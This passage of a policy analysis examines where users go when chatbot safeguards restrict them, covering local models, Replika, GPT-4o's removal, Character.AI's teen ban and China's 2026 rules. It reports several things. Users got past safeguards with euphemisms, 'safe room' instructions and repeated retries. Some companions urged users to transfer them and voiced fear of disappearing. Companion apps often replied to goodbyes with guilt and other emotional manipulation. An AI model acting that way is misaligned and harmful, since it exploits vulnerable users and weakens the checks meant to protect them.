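The number of listings shows how easy it has become to alter a model. New software can do it in minutes, and people often upload the same model in several sizes and file formats. Some listings may have almost no users, while a role-play platform could download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers. Download counts would be a little better as a measure of use, but they include automated downloads and downloads by people who try a model once and delete it.

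Michigan Public also reports that some people use altered models to make pornography, and that others have discussed using them for scams or terrorism. Security researchers and the police have legitimate uses for them too. None of these examples is a person looking for support, but reporters are unlikely to hear about people who do that in private.

Two large US surveys do not show how many people use local models. In a March 2026 survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 adults which AI services they had used in the past week. ChatGPT was the most used, at 31%, while Character.AI and DeepSeek were at 1% each. The survey had no option for local models, so someone who used one might have chosen "Other", as 2% did, or named the company that made the model. Weekly local use among US adults was therefore probably no more than a few percent.

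The October survey in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) defined "AI service" for respondents as consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude, so local users had even less reason to report running a local model. Both surveys covered only adults, and neither estimates how many teenagers or people in distress run local models. Pollsters could start to find out by asking respondents whether they have ever run a chatbot on their own device.

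### What it takes to set one up

Memory is the main hardware limit. People usually run compressed versions of open-weight models, which store each parameter in about half a byte. A compressed model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes and runs on a cheap laptop. One with 30 billion needs about 15 gigabytes and a good laptop, and one with 70 billion needs about 35 gigabytes and expensive equipment. Each also needs some memory for the conversation.

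Many of the strongest open-weight models are much larger. The page for *Solar Open2 250B*, a recent open-weight model, compares it with others of 102 to 310 billion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, a 250-billion-parameter model needs 125 gigabytes of memory. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that anyone with a $400 laptop can now run an altered model, but this is true only of small models.

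People with cheaper equipment may get worse replies. Aquilina and colleagues found that the models that fit on an ordinary laptop were among those that confirmed delusions most often. The open-weight model that did so least often needs about 35 gigabytes. But gpt-oss-20b, which can run on a good laptop, had the fewest faulty replies of the open-weight models that Goel and colleagues tested.

The skill needed to run a local model has fallen faster than the computer memory needed. Desktop apps now let people download a model and chat with it without programming, and phone apps do the same with very small models. Choosing among thousands of models with cryptic names is harder. Someone who wants to replace a companion chatbot also has to recreate its character and supply its memories, as some Chinese users tried to do in 2026.

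For ordinary tasks, the quality gap depends on what the user can run. The gap is very small at the top end, at least in coding. In an August 2026 test by Ruby on Rails (2026), a web-software project, the open-weight Kimi K3 finished one run behind the leading hosted model, Claude Opus 5. Smaller models are less capable, and people tend to avoid them when they have the choice. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share among the open-weight models on OpenRouter, where customers don't need their own hardware.

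People are therefore unlikely to set up a local model in the middle of a crisis, but they have to do it only once. Someone who installs one out of curiosity, or to write fiction, will already have it the next time they feel suicidal. Opening it then takes almost no effort, and they could turn to it as soon as a hosted chatbot refuses a request.

### Why some people prefer a local model

The strongest argument for local models is privacy. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, most of the young people who had asked chatbots for mental-health advice had told nobody. Some at-risk users may have good reasons for secrecy. A teenager's parents may be the cause of the distress, and an adult may fear a police visit or the loss of a job or professional licence. If the only chatbot available might alert someone, these people may say nothing, whereas a local model at least lets them describe the problem.

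This privacy has limits. Chats may stay on the computer, where a relative who shares it can read them. Many people who want privacy will end up using a role-play platform, whose operator can read everything. Complete privacy also means that nobody will notice if the user gets worse.

A downloaded model also stays the same, while a company can change or retire a hosted model overnight. Singh and colleagues cite research on an online community for people with AI partners, some of whom grieved when a new version replaced the one they knew. Belli and colleagues, who rely on hosted models to run VERA-MH, warn that companies can alter them without notice and suggest open-weight models as a possible replacement. But a downloaded model keeps its faults, so someone who uses a 2024 model for years will miss any later improvement in how models handle delusions.

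Some people defend unrestricted models as a matter of freedom. One developer of software that alters models complained to NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. This is a serious argument about who should control AI, but it has little to do with privacy or stability, which any local model provides whether or not someone has removed its refusals.

At-risk users do have one good reason to want fewer refusals: they may want to talk about suicide without being turned away. Better instructions can prevent many of these refusals without altering the model. With the clinicians' plan, Llama-3.1-8B refused or avoided 1.4% of Reddit posts, down from 12.9%, and Phi-4-mini refused or avoided 10.7%, down from 21.5%. The plan also made faulty replies much rarer, whereas suppressing refusals directly had usually made such replies more common.

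## Adults who lost a companion: Replika and GPT-4o

An *AI companion* is a chatbot that someone treats as a friend, partner or confidant. Adults with a companion have a reason to look elsewhere when a company restricts or removes it. Many of them post about it online, so researchers know more about them than about most other users who encounter a safeguard. Some of the changes they faced were safeguards and others were business decisions, but users can respond to both in much the same ways, by accepting the new version, giving up, protesting, or rebuilding the companion somewhere else.

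### Replika in February 2023

The US company Luka runs Replika, a companion app. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content through the app. The company had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. It tightened its age checks and also removed erotic role-play, a feature for paying subscribers, worldwide. Users whose companions had flirted back a day earlier now got the reply "let's change the subject".

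*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed. Replika had not warned its users. Some wrote on Reddit that they were "in crisis" or felt sexually rejected, and forum moderators posted links to suicide helplines. On 24 March Luka let anyone who had signed up before 1 February go back to the old version, but the restriction stayed in place for people who joined later.

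To measure attachment, De Freitas and colleagues also asked 101 Replika users, recruited from Reddit, to rate several relationships for closeness, support and satisfaction. On all three, users rated Replika above a close friend and below a close family member. In a second survey, 120 users rated how much they would mourn losing various things for ever. On a 100-point scale, Replika averaged 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. Both surveys drew on fan communities, so typical users are probably less attached.

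The researchers then used software to classify the tone of 3,072 posts from Replika forums in the 33 days before the change and 9,721 posts from the 26 days after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The share of posts that were negative rose by about 11 percentage points. That share had fallen by about one point over the same weeks of 2022, and it fell by about four around another Replika update in June 2023.

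De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the update led to mourning and worse mental health. Their comparisons make it unlikely that the season, or updates in general, explain the angrier and sadder posts. The posts are weaker evidence that users' mental health worsened. Roughly four times as many appeared each day after the change, so many of the people posting in February may not have posted in January. The main comparison also stops on 28 February, before Luka backed down, and covers only forums about Replika, where people who had left for another app had less reason to post.

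The break-even formula assumed that a safeguard lowers harm for the people who stay. Among adults who were attached to their companions, Replika's change may have raised it, at least for several weeks. If *b* is above *a*, and the alternatives are no better than the old Replika, the safeguard cannot reduce average harm for that group, however many leave. The argument for it then depends on the benefit to other people, such as the minors the Italian regulator wanted to protect. De Freitas and colleagues did not study minors.

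### Looking for an app with looser rules

*Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) gives the best indication of how often tighter filters send people looking for another app. The researchers used keywords and language patterns to narrow 1.38 million Reddit posts to 3,292, from 2017 to 2025, in which people described their own romance with a chatbot. Five forums about Replika and Character.AI supplied 94% of these posts.

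About 26% of the posts were mainly about what the company allowed, including sexual filters, moderation and deleted chats. The odds that a post fell into this group rose by about 36% a year. Chang and colleagues describe requests and recommendations for other apps as "common" within the group, mostly for apps with looser moderation and more freedom for erotic chat. They do not give a percentage for these requests and recommendations in their account of the group, but posts in the group that contained them could make up at most about a quarter of the sample.

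Asking for an alternative also doesn't show that a user switched to one. About 91% of the people who posted appear in the data only once, so the researchers could not track what they did next. Several wrote that they had abandoned a particular app, often because they could not understand its rules or reach its staff, but had not given up on AI romance. People who gave it up altogether would have had less reason to post in these forums, so the data probably understate how many users stopped.

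### GPT-4o and the #Keep4o protest

OpenAI did not market GPT-4o as a companion, but many ChatGPT users became attached to it. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update within days because it made the model too flattering. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, made it the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) classes the removal as product development, not a safety measure. Users began protesting within hours, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days as an optional older model.

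That September, OpenAI introduced a safeguard that routed sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Some users complained that it interrupted established conversations and took them away from the model they preferred. One of the 20 companion users interviewed in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) noticed a change of tone and a blue badge under the reply. The user, who said "I felt stigmatized just for having a feeling," filed a disability-rights complaint against OpenAI. Another interviewee preferred Gemini's fixed disclaimers, which gave a warning without changing how the chatbot talked.

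In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would allow mature content for adults who verified their age, which might have persuaded some companion users to stay. It dropped the plan in March 2026. By mid-2026 it had also retired GPT-4o, citing product consolidation and improved customisation.

### Why some protested and others moved

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the August protest using 1,482 English-language posts on X from 381 accounts, all with the hashtag #keep4o and dated 6 to 14 August. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% said the user depended on it for work or other practical tasks. Few posts described moving to another company's chatbot.

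Lai thinks this is because many users believed that their companion could not exist outside GPT-4o. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote of their companion. Someone who believes this can't move the companion to another model and can get it back only by persuading OpenAI to restore GPT-4o. The protesters often presented the loss as a violation of their rights. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% made claims about rights, consent or a say in the decision, compared with 14.9% of the others.

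For *Large Language Lovers* (2026), Lee, Bo and colleagues analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, along with 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. They cite six interviewees as examples of people who moved a companion from ChatGPT to another chatbot. Two chose xAI's Grok, and one each chose Claude, Gemini, Mistral's Le Chat and a local model.

These users generally moved a companion by copying its instructions and memory logs into the new chatbot. Many already kept such records to give the relationship continuity and preserve the companion's character, which saved much of the work of rebuilding it. The results were close but not identical. One interviewee found that her companion said the same things on Grok, "maybe a little less poetic". Another accepted that his would be "a little bit different".

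Many participants told Lee and colleagues that their companion had urged them to transfer it, and some companions had written about panic or a fear of disappearing. The interviewee who moved to a local model was one of those who reported this panic. A chatbot that acts as a devoted partner may therefore add to the pressure to leave the service just as its maker is trying to reduce users' attachment.

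The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to. The posts Lai studied all carried a hashtag asking OpenAI to keep the model, so they leave out anyone who moved elsewhere without protesting. They also cover only nine days, during which OpenAI restored GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues gathered their data between October and December. By then, users had had time to learn how to move a companion, and the new routing had given them another reason to do so.

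A company that reverses a decision quickly may keep many users who would otherwise have left. In the earlier illustration, users took 30 days on average to find a substitute. At that rate, about 15% would have moved after five days and about 80% after the seven weeks that Luka took to reverse its decision.

Users' beliefs about what a companion is also affect how they respond to losing it. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, studied the end of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023 after about a week's notice. She collected open-ended answers from 58 users around the time of the shutdown. Many described it as a death, and many tried to recreate their companion on another service, without help from Soulmate. One user who had lost a companion called Anne told Banks, "I hope she can come back," Scientific American reported. According to Lai's summary of the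 study, people tried to recreate the companion when they thought of it as portable, and grieved when they thought it belonged to that one app.

None of these findings gives a displacement rate. Lee and colleagues recruited mainly through companion communities, where people who had lost interest were unlikely to see the invitation. The fact that six of 13 participants moved is therefore weak evidence about companion users in general, and weaker still about people who use ChatGPT for occasional emotional support.

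### Staying without the protection

Some users kept their accounts and found ways around the safeguards. Lee and colleagues describe an interviewee who wrote "glow" instead of "love" to avoid triggering ChatGPT's restrictions. Others wrote instructions describing an imaginary safe room where they could talk freely, or added a statement that they knew the relationship was a simulation. Most interviewees repeated particular phrases that seemed to bring back their companion's old personality after an update. One refused to use jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its rules, because she felt it would be like trying to hack her companion.

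Getting past a restriction could take little effort. One person whom Eom and colleagues interviewed described pressing retry after a refusal until the chatbot complied, on about the fifth attempt. After that, it seemed to resist less and less.

This complicates the break-even formula, which divides users into those who stay with the safeguard and those who move. A person who stays and evades it may face nearly the same harm as before, so *b* is closer to *a* than tests of the safeguard suggest. OpenAI could still see the conversation, though, and act on a clear sign of suicidal intent.

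### Where the movers ended up

Moves to local models were unusual, accounting for one of the six that Lee and colleagues list. Two of Eom and colleagues' 20 interviewees also ran local models, but because of privacy concerns rather than because a safeguard had blocked them. The two teams recruited from some of the same Reddit forums in late 2025, so their samples may overlap. The samples are far too small to estimate how many users switch to local models, but they are consistent with the expectation that most people who leave one hosted chatbot go to another.

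Whether these moves raised a user's risk depends on which chatbot they left and which they chose. On the test of scripted delusional conversations described earlier, GPT-4o scored much worse than Claude Sonnet 4 and slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A delusion-prone user who moved a companion from GPT-4o to Claude might therefore have ended up better off, and one who moved to Gemini slightly worse off. The test did not include Grok, which several of Lee and colleagues' interviewees praised for its relative lack of restrictions.

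However, those scores reflect the models' default behaviour. Someone who moves a companion also brings pages of instructions and shared history, written to reproduce the old personality, and these could restore some of the old faults. The tests in the previous section did not include such material. A test of moved companions would run the same conversations with and without a typical set of memory logs.

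The people who moved may also have been more vulnerable than average. About half of Lee and colleagues' interviewees described past trauma, including bereavement. But the study had no comparison group of ChatGPT users who accepted the change, so it could not show whether vulnerable people were more likely to leave. Some interviewees said their companion had made them less lonely or helped them regulate their emotions, so successfully rebuilding it might prevent harm to them.

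### Distress after 19 disruptions

Companies are likely to make more changes of this kind. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, expect companions to end more often as laws require more protection for vulnerable users. To try to measure the effects of such changes, Do and colleagues compiled 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including the Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o cases and Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s.

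Companies made half of the 30 changes for safety or regulatory reasons. This category is broader than user protection, since it includes the removal of copyrighted characters and changes that app stores demanded. Eleven disruptions had commercial or organisational causes, such as a failed funding round, and five came from product development. (One disruption had two causes.)

Do and colleagues looked for changes in users' language around the 19 disruptions that had a clear date and enough Reddit activity to analyze. They collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums, covering the period from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after it. They used software to estimate what share of each day's messages expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and a separate word list to score language associated with grief.

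The researchers then used an *interrupted time-series* model, which estimates how a trend would have continued without an event and compares that with what happened. Slightly simplified, the expected level of distress on day *t* is:

α + βt + λx(t) + D(t) × (θ + ψt)

The first two terms are the forum's usual level and its existing trend. The third adjusts for the mood elsewhere on Reddit, using forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, so that the model does not attribute the effect of widely upsetting news to the chatbot company. *D(t)* is 0 before the disruption and 1 from the day it begins, so *θ* is the sudden jump and *ψ* is the change in the daily trend afterwards. The model estimates all 19 disruptions together, which keeps one small, noisy forum from having too much influence.

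For a disruption with average risk factors, the immediate changes were:

| Type of language | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Odds up 10.1% | 0.3% to 20.6% |
| Suicidal expression | Odds up 11.5% | −1.2% to 25.3% |
| Stress | Odds up 5.8% | 0.2% to 11.9% |
| Grief (emotional intensity) | Up 0.23 standard deviations | Includes zero |

These are modest changes. If 2% of messages had expressed suicidal thoughts before a disruption, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%. The estimates are also imprecise. Do and colleagues chose which results to report by limiting how often they would get the direction of a change wrong, so the reported results include two whose intervals contain zero. The evidence that distress increased is reasonably good, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

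### Why some disruptions seemed worse

Do and colleagues rated each disruption as high or low on four risk factors and compared the jumps in distress. The counts below cover all 30 disruptions, but the comparisons cover only the 19 with Reddit data.

| Risk factor | Disruptions rated high | Immediate difference from those rated low |
|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity: users lose something that sustained the relationship | 22 | Higher odds of suicidal expression (46%), loneliness (35%), stress (12%) and depression (10%) |
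| Vulnerable population | 9 | No clear difference |
| Poor communication beforehand | 20 | No clear difference |
| No practical help with the transition | 22 | Higher odds of loneliness (49%) and depression (8%) |

Users can feel that a relationship has ended even when the company keeps the companion online. Five of the 30 disruptions narrowed what users could say or do with a companion that remained available, as ChatGPT's routing did. All five were for safety or regulatory reasons, and Do and colleagues rated each one high on relational discontinuity. None came with adequate notice, and only one came with practical help. Some of the distress after a safeguard may therefore come from how the company introduces it, and notice or a way to export chats might reduce that distress.

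The study found no clear result for vulnerable populations, but they may still have coped worse than everyone else. Only nine of the 30 disruptions specifically affected children or people with health problems, and some of those may not have had enough Reddit data. The researchers also could not tell which users of a general forum were vulnerable. Poor communication made no clear difference at first, but the odds of depressed language then rose by about 1.4% a day relative to disruptions that companies had explained in advance.

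These results describe forum posts, and the rise could have several causes. The same people may have become more distressed, distressed people may have posted more often, or new people may have arrived to complain. The software may also have misread some posts. It learned to recognise suicidal language from a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and users who describe losing a companion as a death may use similar words. The forum data also cannot show whether anyone attempted suicide, sought help or slept badly.

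The sample probably leans towards the worst cases, because Do and colleagues included a disruption only if users lost all access to a companion or there was a documented negative reaction. The study also did not measure the benefits of the 15 safety and regulatory changes, such as sparing a teenager a sexual conversation or no longer encouraging a user's delusion, so it cannot show whether any of the changes did more harm than good.

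Displacement could also distort the results over time. After disruptions with high relational discontinuity, the extra anxiety, depression and stress faded over the two weeks. Do and colleagues suggest that users may have adapted, lost interest, moved to another platform or rebuilt the relationship. If the most distressed users moved to another chatbot and began posting in its forum, the original forum would look calmer even if none of them felt better.

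## Teenagers shut out of Character.AI

Replika and OpenAI changed how a companion behaved, but in November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from chatting freely with its characters at all. Everyone it identified as a minor lost this access within a few months, which should make the ban a good test of displacement. However, the public evidence is mostly traffic estimates and interviews with people who profited from the ban.

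### The ban

Character.AI's users create and publish characters and talk to those made by others. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself minutes after talking to one of its chatbots. Two Texas families also sued, over children aged 11 and 17. According to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025), the families alleged that a chatbot had told one child to self-harm and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on screen time. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection regulator, was investigating Character.AI and six other companies over their chatbots' effects on children.

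On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end "open-ended" chats for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day, and that limit would shrink over the following weeks. After the change, they could still make videos and stories with the characters.

Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* reports that a group of teenage heavy users got several more weeks of hour-long chats with characters they already knew. This may have eased the loss for those most likely to look for a replacement, but it also means that before-and-after comparisons have no single cutoff date.

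The company said it would introduce an age-assurance system to sort users into age groups. Such systems can rely on a stated birth date, an estimate based on the user's behaviour, or proof such as an identity document, and some are much easier to fool than others. Garcia called the plan "meaningless without transparency" about the method, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, also complained that the company had not explained how it would verify ages.

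A year later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of state attorneys general argued in a notice to a court that the ban applied only to users the company correctly identified as minors, that users could get around it, and that it did not cover the Stories feature. They wanted any future owner to check ages by more than a self-declared birth date. They also thought Character.AI had probably recorded many minors as adults between 2022 and 2025, so the number of teenagers who should have lost access is unknown.

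### Lawsuits, losses and a sale

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders, agreed in principle to settle several of the families' lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). That month Kentucky sued Character.AI, in what *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes as the first such case by a state. During the year, Character.AI also announced more monitoring of conversations and more help for users who mention suicide or self-harm (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

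Adults also had reasons to leave Character.AI. Filters and moderation were a common subject in the Replika and Character.AI posts that Chang and colleagues studied. Koebler (2026) writes in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that Character.AI had made its product worse to save money. A rival that grew in 2026 may therefore have gained frustrated adults as well as teenagers.

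Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) describes a sworn declaration to the court by the chief executive, Colin Adams. Monthly advertising revenue had grown from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, and subscriptions brought in another $2.8 million, but the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. According to Koebler, the company told the court that its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot company cannot afford to exclude teenagers.

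Character.AI had cut some costs by adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own, according to Adams' declaration, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Open-weight models therefore powered both the platform that shut teenagers out and some that took them in. The platforms differed in how their operators altered the models and whom they let in.

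After an auction in December, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC to take over the platform for more than $32 million. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate licence to some of the technology for $20 million. A judge still has to approve both deals, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December 2026.

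Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that the sale would hand over private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). The company has since said that under-18 accounts and their data will not go to the buyer (Character.AI Team, 2026, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*). That may not help teenagers the company recorded as adults. The states also warned that the ban was voluntary, so a new owner could reverse it.

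### How smaller platforms recruited former users

The most detailed account of where teenagers went is the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (June 2026). The Bureau, a British non-profit newsroom, reviewed dozens of companion and role-play platforms and interviewed four developers. After the ban, many teenagers pleaded for alternatives on Reddit, and developers offered them some there.

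Dennis Colley launched HereHaven from Canada in January 2026. "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it," he told the Bureau. He said his core users were "16 to 25, give or take", which includes minors, but did not say how many users were under 18.

Minh Luong built OpenCharacter in London and ran it alone until he sold it. He said users arrived from Character.AI communities "almost immediately", and he gained the first 10,000 by commenting on Reddit posts and paying a few TikTok influencers. By his account, the platform now has 100,000 users, who skew young and mostly use it for romantic or sexual role-play, but he collected no data on their ages. He gave no dates for this growth, so some of it may have come before the ban. The 100,000 may also include people who signed up once and never returned.

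OpenCharacter is the investigation's closest example of users moving from a chatbot with safeguards to an open-weight model. Luong let people connect their own models, including open-weight ones with their safeguards removed, which would "pretty much say anything". A teenager could therefore use an unrestricted model through an ordinary website, without a powerful computer. Connecting a model still takes some effort, and Luong did not say how many people did it.

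The other two platforms show how little it takes to enter this market. Noé Campo built Seewa AI in Paris in three weeks and promoted it on Discord and a list of more than 40 Reddit pages. It had nearly 400 users and earned about $100 a month. Rudolf Fancsiki and his wife run AICHIKI from Romania and review flagged content themselves.

Many of the platforms the Bureau examined had no real age check, and often users only had to tick a box. Fancsiki raised AICHIKI's stated minimum age from 13 to 16 but said stronger verification would drive users away. He is probably right, since a platform that recruits people shut out by another platform's age check has little to gain from adding its own.

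The move did not give teenagers much privacy either. Seewa's website promised that conversations were encrypted and stayed between user and companion, but Campo could read all of them. He could also see the photos people uploaded, about a third of which his software had tagged as "intimate". Luong had read many OpenCharacter chats and found some "quite disturbing". A teenager who leaves a large company to avoid being watched may end up sharing the same secrets with a stranger, who has no crisis team and may have no way to contact a parent.

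### How many teenagers moved

The figures for Character.AI and its rivals count different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 184 million | Character.AI website visits a month worldwide, around the time of the ban | Jones |
| 21.6 million | US Character.AI accounts created by March 2025 | Bot Mutiny |
| 2.1 million | Those US accounts with a declared age under 18 | Bot Mutiny |
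| 12 million | Character.AI's monthly active users worldwide, as given to the court in October 2026 | Rijo |
| 100,000 | OpenCharacter users, by its founder's account | The Bureau |
| Nearly 400 | Seewa AI users | The Bureau |

Even if every OpenCharacter user were an American teenager from Character.AI, they would equal less than 5% of the 2.1 million accounts registered to minors. But many of those accounts must have been inactive. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a court filing that puts current and past users at about 163 million, more than 13 times the number of monthly users. The number of teenagers still chatting in November 2025 could therefore have been far below 2.1 million, and OpenCharacter's possible share of them far above 5%.

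Some teenagers also went to larger uncensored platforms, for which the Bureau gives no user numbers. None of the figures above shows whether a rival's traffic or downloads changed after the ban.

Character.AI's user figures don't reliably show the effect of the ban. The attorneys general cited more than 20 million monthly users, whereas Adams gave 12 million. But Adams did not say whether his figure came from before or after the ban, and the two figures may be based on different definitions of a user.

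Better traffic data would not settle the matter either, because teenagers could respond to the ban by moving to another service, stopping using chatbots, or staying on Character.AI by passing as adults. The table shows two hypothetical outcomes for a million teenagers on Character.AI.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers who move to rivals | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| Teenagers who stop | 400,000 | 650,000 |
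| Teenagers who stay as "adults" | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Adults who leave for rivals | 0 | 250,000 |
| New adults who join Character.AI | 0 | 250,000 |
| **Change in Character.AI's users** | **−700,000** | **−700,000** |
| **Change in rivals' users** | **+300,000** | **+300,000** |

An outsider would see the same two totals in both cases, although the displacement rate is 30% in one and 5% in the other. Age breakdowns would help, but Similarweb, which supplies the traffic estimates Jones uses, does not report under-18s separately. Its website figures also leave out app use, and would not show whether a teenager who already used a rival had begun spending more time there.

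The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has the broadest estimate of this market. According to the Bureau, the Institute analysed 110 AI companion sites and found that people in the UK visit them 46 to 91 million times a month. Similarweb estimated that Character.AI's US web visitors came back 26 times a month on average. If UK visitors to companion sites came back as often, that range would correspond to about 1.8 to 3.5 million people, or fewer if many of them used several sites. That is a large market, but the estimate covers all ages and does not show how much of the traffic existed before the ban.

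### Whether the destinations are worse

Rivals have to be compared with Character.AI as it was before the ban, when its standards were low. In October 2025 the Bureau found a character there modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, with more than 3,000 logged conversations. Nolan recounts that the character kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child.

On the smaller platforms, the Bureau found a popular character looking for a "perfect suicide partner" and another written as an uncle with a "twisted and forbidden" love for the user. These examples do not show how often teenagers meet such characters. Character.AI removed several characters that the Bureau reported. A developer working alone may be slower to act, and one who lets people connect their own models has less control over the replies. In the tests by Goel and colleagues described earlier, suppressing a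 model's refusals usually made its replies to suicidal posts worse.

Julian De Freitas, the first author of the Replika study, analysed 1,200 exchanges in which users said goodbye to a chatbot on one of the six most-downloaded companion apps. In 37.4% of them, the reply was emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or implying that they could not leave. A follow-up study found that these tactics raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, the Bureau reports. A lonely teenager may find it hard to stop using such an app.

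However, Character.AI was one of the six apps, alongside Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. The 37.4% figure therefore covers both the app teenagers left and apps they may have moved to, so it cannot show that the move made things worse. A separate rate for each app would be more useful, as would the same test on small platforms such as HereHaven.

The total harm also depends on how long people chat. Luong said that the average OpenCharacter user spent about 30 minutes a day there, and the top 1% three to four hours. Adams told the court that Character.AI's active users averaged 120 minutes a day. On those figures, OpenCharacter would have to be four times as harmful per minute to do as much damage per user. But Similarweb estimates that users of Character.AI's US website visit 26 times a month for about 18 minutes each time, or only 16 minutes a day, which would mean that OpenCharacter users spend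 more time chatting. The estimates differ too much to show whether a typical teenager's use rose or fell after moving.

### Two readings of the ban

The earlier break-even formula becomes simpler here. Teenagers who passed as adults face roughly the same harm as before, so they count neither for nor against the ban. What matters is the balance between those who moved and those who stopped. With *a* as the average harm before the ban, *c* the harm at the destination and *d* the harm after stopping, the ban helps if:

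m / s < (a − d) / (c − a)

Here *m* is the share who moved and *s* the share who stopped. The formula applies when rivals are worse than the old Character.AI and stopping is better. With invented values of 10 for *a*, 20 for *c* and 4 for *d*, the right-hand side is 0.6. The ban could then do good overall even with quite a high displacement rate, as long as fewer than six teenagers move for every ten who stop. The formula assumes that the movers and the others were equally at risk to begin with.

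Critics can argue that the ban sent teenagers to less safe competitors. Jain told the Bureau that the smaller competitors were in "a race to the bottom". Cristina López G, a former analyst at the research company Graphika who co-wrote its report on harmful chatbots, doubts that banning small sites one by one would help much either. "You don't eliminate demand," she said, adding that some users now teach each other to build chatbots without any safeguards. Those users could end up where no operator can monitor them, though she did not say how many there are or whether they are teenagers.

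The ban may instead have spared most teenagers. For many of them, Character.AI may have been one entertainment among several, and when they lost it they may have simply done something else. People who stop have little reason to post on Reddit, and a reporter who interviews developers of rival platforms will not meet them. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families, told Bloomberg Government that the ban appeared to be "a big step". But teenagers who left Character.AI did not necessarily benefit. When the company announced the ban, Jain warned that suddenly cutting off emotionally dependent users could harm them. If so, *d* could be higher than *a* for that group.

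The Bureau's evidence shows that some former users moved and that developers sought them out. It does not support the claim that most teenagers moved, and there is even less direct evidence for the second reading. The ban probably helped casual users, who had the least reason to look for a substitute. Its effect is much less certain for the most attached teenagers, for whom a bad substitute would matter most.

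Character.AI may be able to estimate roughly how many teenagers lied about their age and stayed. The attorneys general list device identifiers among its records, so the company could check how often a device previously used by a declared minor reappeared under an adult account. This check would not distinguish teenagers who moved to other chatbots from those who stopped using chatbots. To learn that, researchers would have to ask the teenagers themselves, preferably without their parents present.

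## China's 2026 rules on companion chatbots

Users who disliked what Replika, OpenAI or Character.AI had done could look for a rival with looser rules. In July 2026 China brought in rules for every company that offers companion chatbots to its public, so the nearest rivals came under the same rules on the same day. This should lower both *b* and *c*, the harm at the destination, in the break-even formula. With the earlier values of 10 for *a*, 6 for *b* and 20 for *c*, the break-even rate is 29%. If the rules cut *c* to 12, the rate rises to 67%. If only half of the people who move face that lower harm, and the rest go somewhere the rules don't apply and harm is still 20, the rate is 40%.

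### What the Measures require

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所) translated all 32 articles into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The Measures cover services that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction by imitating a human personality and way of talking. Customer service, work assistants and teaching tools are excluded unless they involve that kind of interaction.

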